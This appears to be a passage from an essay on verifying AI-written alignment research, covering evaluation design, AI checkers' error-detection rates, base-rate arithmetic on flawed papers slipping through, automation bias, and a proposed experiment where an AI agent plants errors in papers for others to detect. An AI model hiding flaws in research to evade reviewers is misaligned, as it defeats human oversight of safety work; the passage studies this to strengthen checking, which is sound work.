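Another reply is that people don't need to judge every argument if they can score the results. Leike lists several areas of alignment research with usable measures, including the weak-to-strong problem and automated tests of a model's behaviour. Formal proofs can also settle some mathematical claims. For such work, Anthropic suggests the bottleneck may shift from having ideas to designing good evaluations. A few specialists could then spend weeks on one test for thousands of experiments, but a flaw in that test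 would affect every result that depends on it.

Human research also contains many errors, so AI-written research doesn't have to be flawless to be an improvement. If both had the same share of flawed papers and people caught the flaws equally often, AI would increase the number of sound findings without making any single paper less trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same basic problem, but expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. A commenter on Leike's 2026 post wrote that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, which may not happen if one model does most of the research.

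The most promising reply is that AI checkers are improving quickly. The best model found up to 99% of the errors planted in recent trial reports. Suppose 100 of 1,000 safety papers are flawed, and a checker catches 95% of the flawed papers but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Five flawed papers would pass, making up 0.6% of all the papers that pass. People would then have to look at the 185 flagged papers. If each had one criticism that took nine and a half minutes to judge, the job would take about 29 hours instead of 1,830.

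The 95% catch rate may be far too high for safety research, since the known rates come from familiar types of error. If 30 of the 100 flawed papers had flaws that current models can't recognise, about 33 flawed papers would pass, making up 4% of all papers that passed. Adding more models that miss the same flaws wouldn't help. People would have to find those flaws, and the prevalence effect and automation bias could make them more likely to miss them if the AI checker had already removed nearly all the other flawed papers.

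Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would look for them with AI help. The result would be a detection rate for the kind of work a safety assessment depends on.
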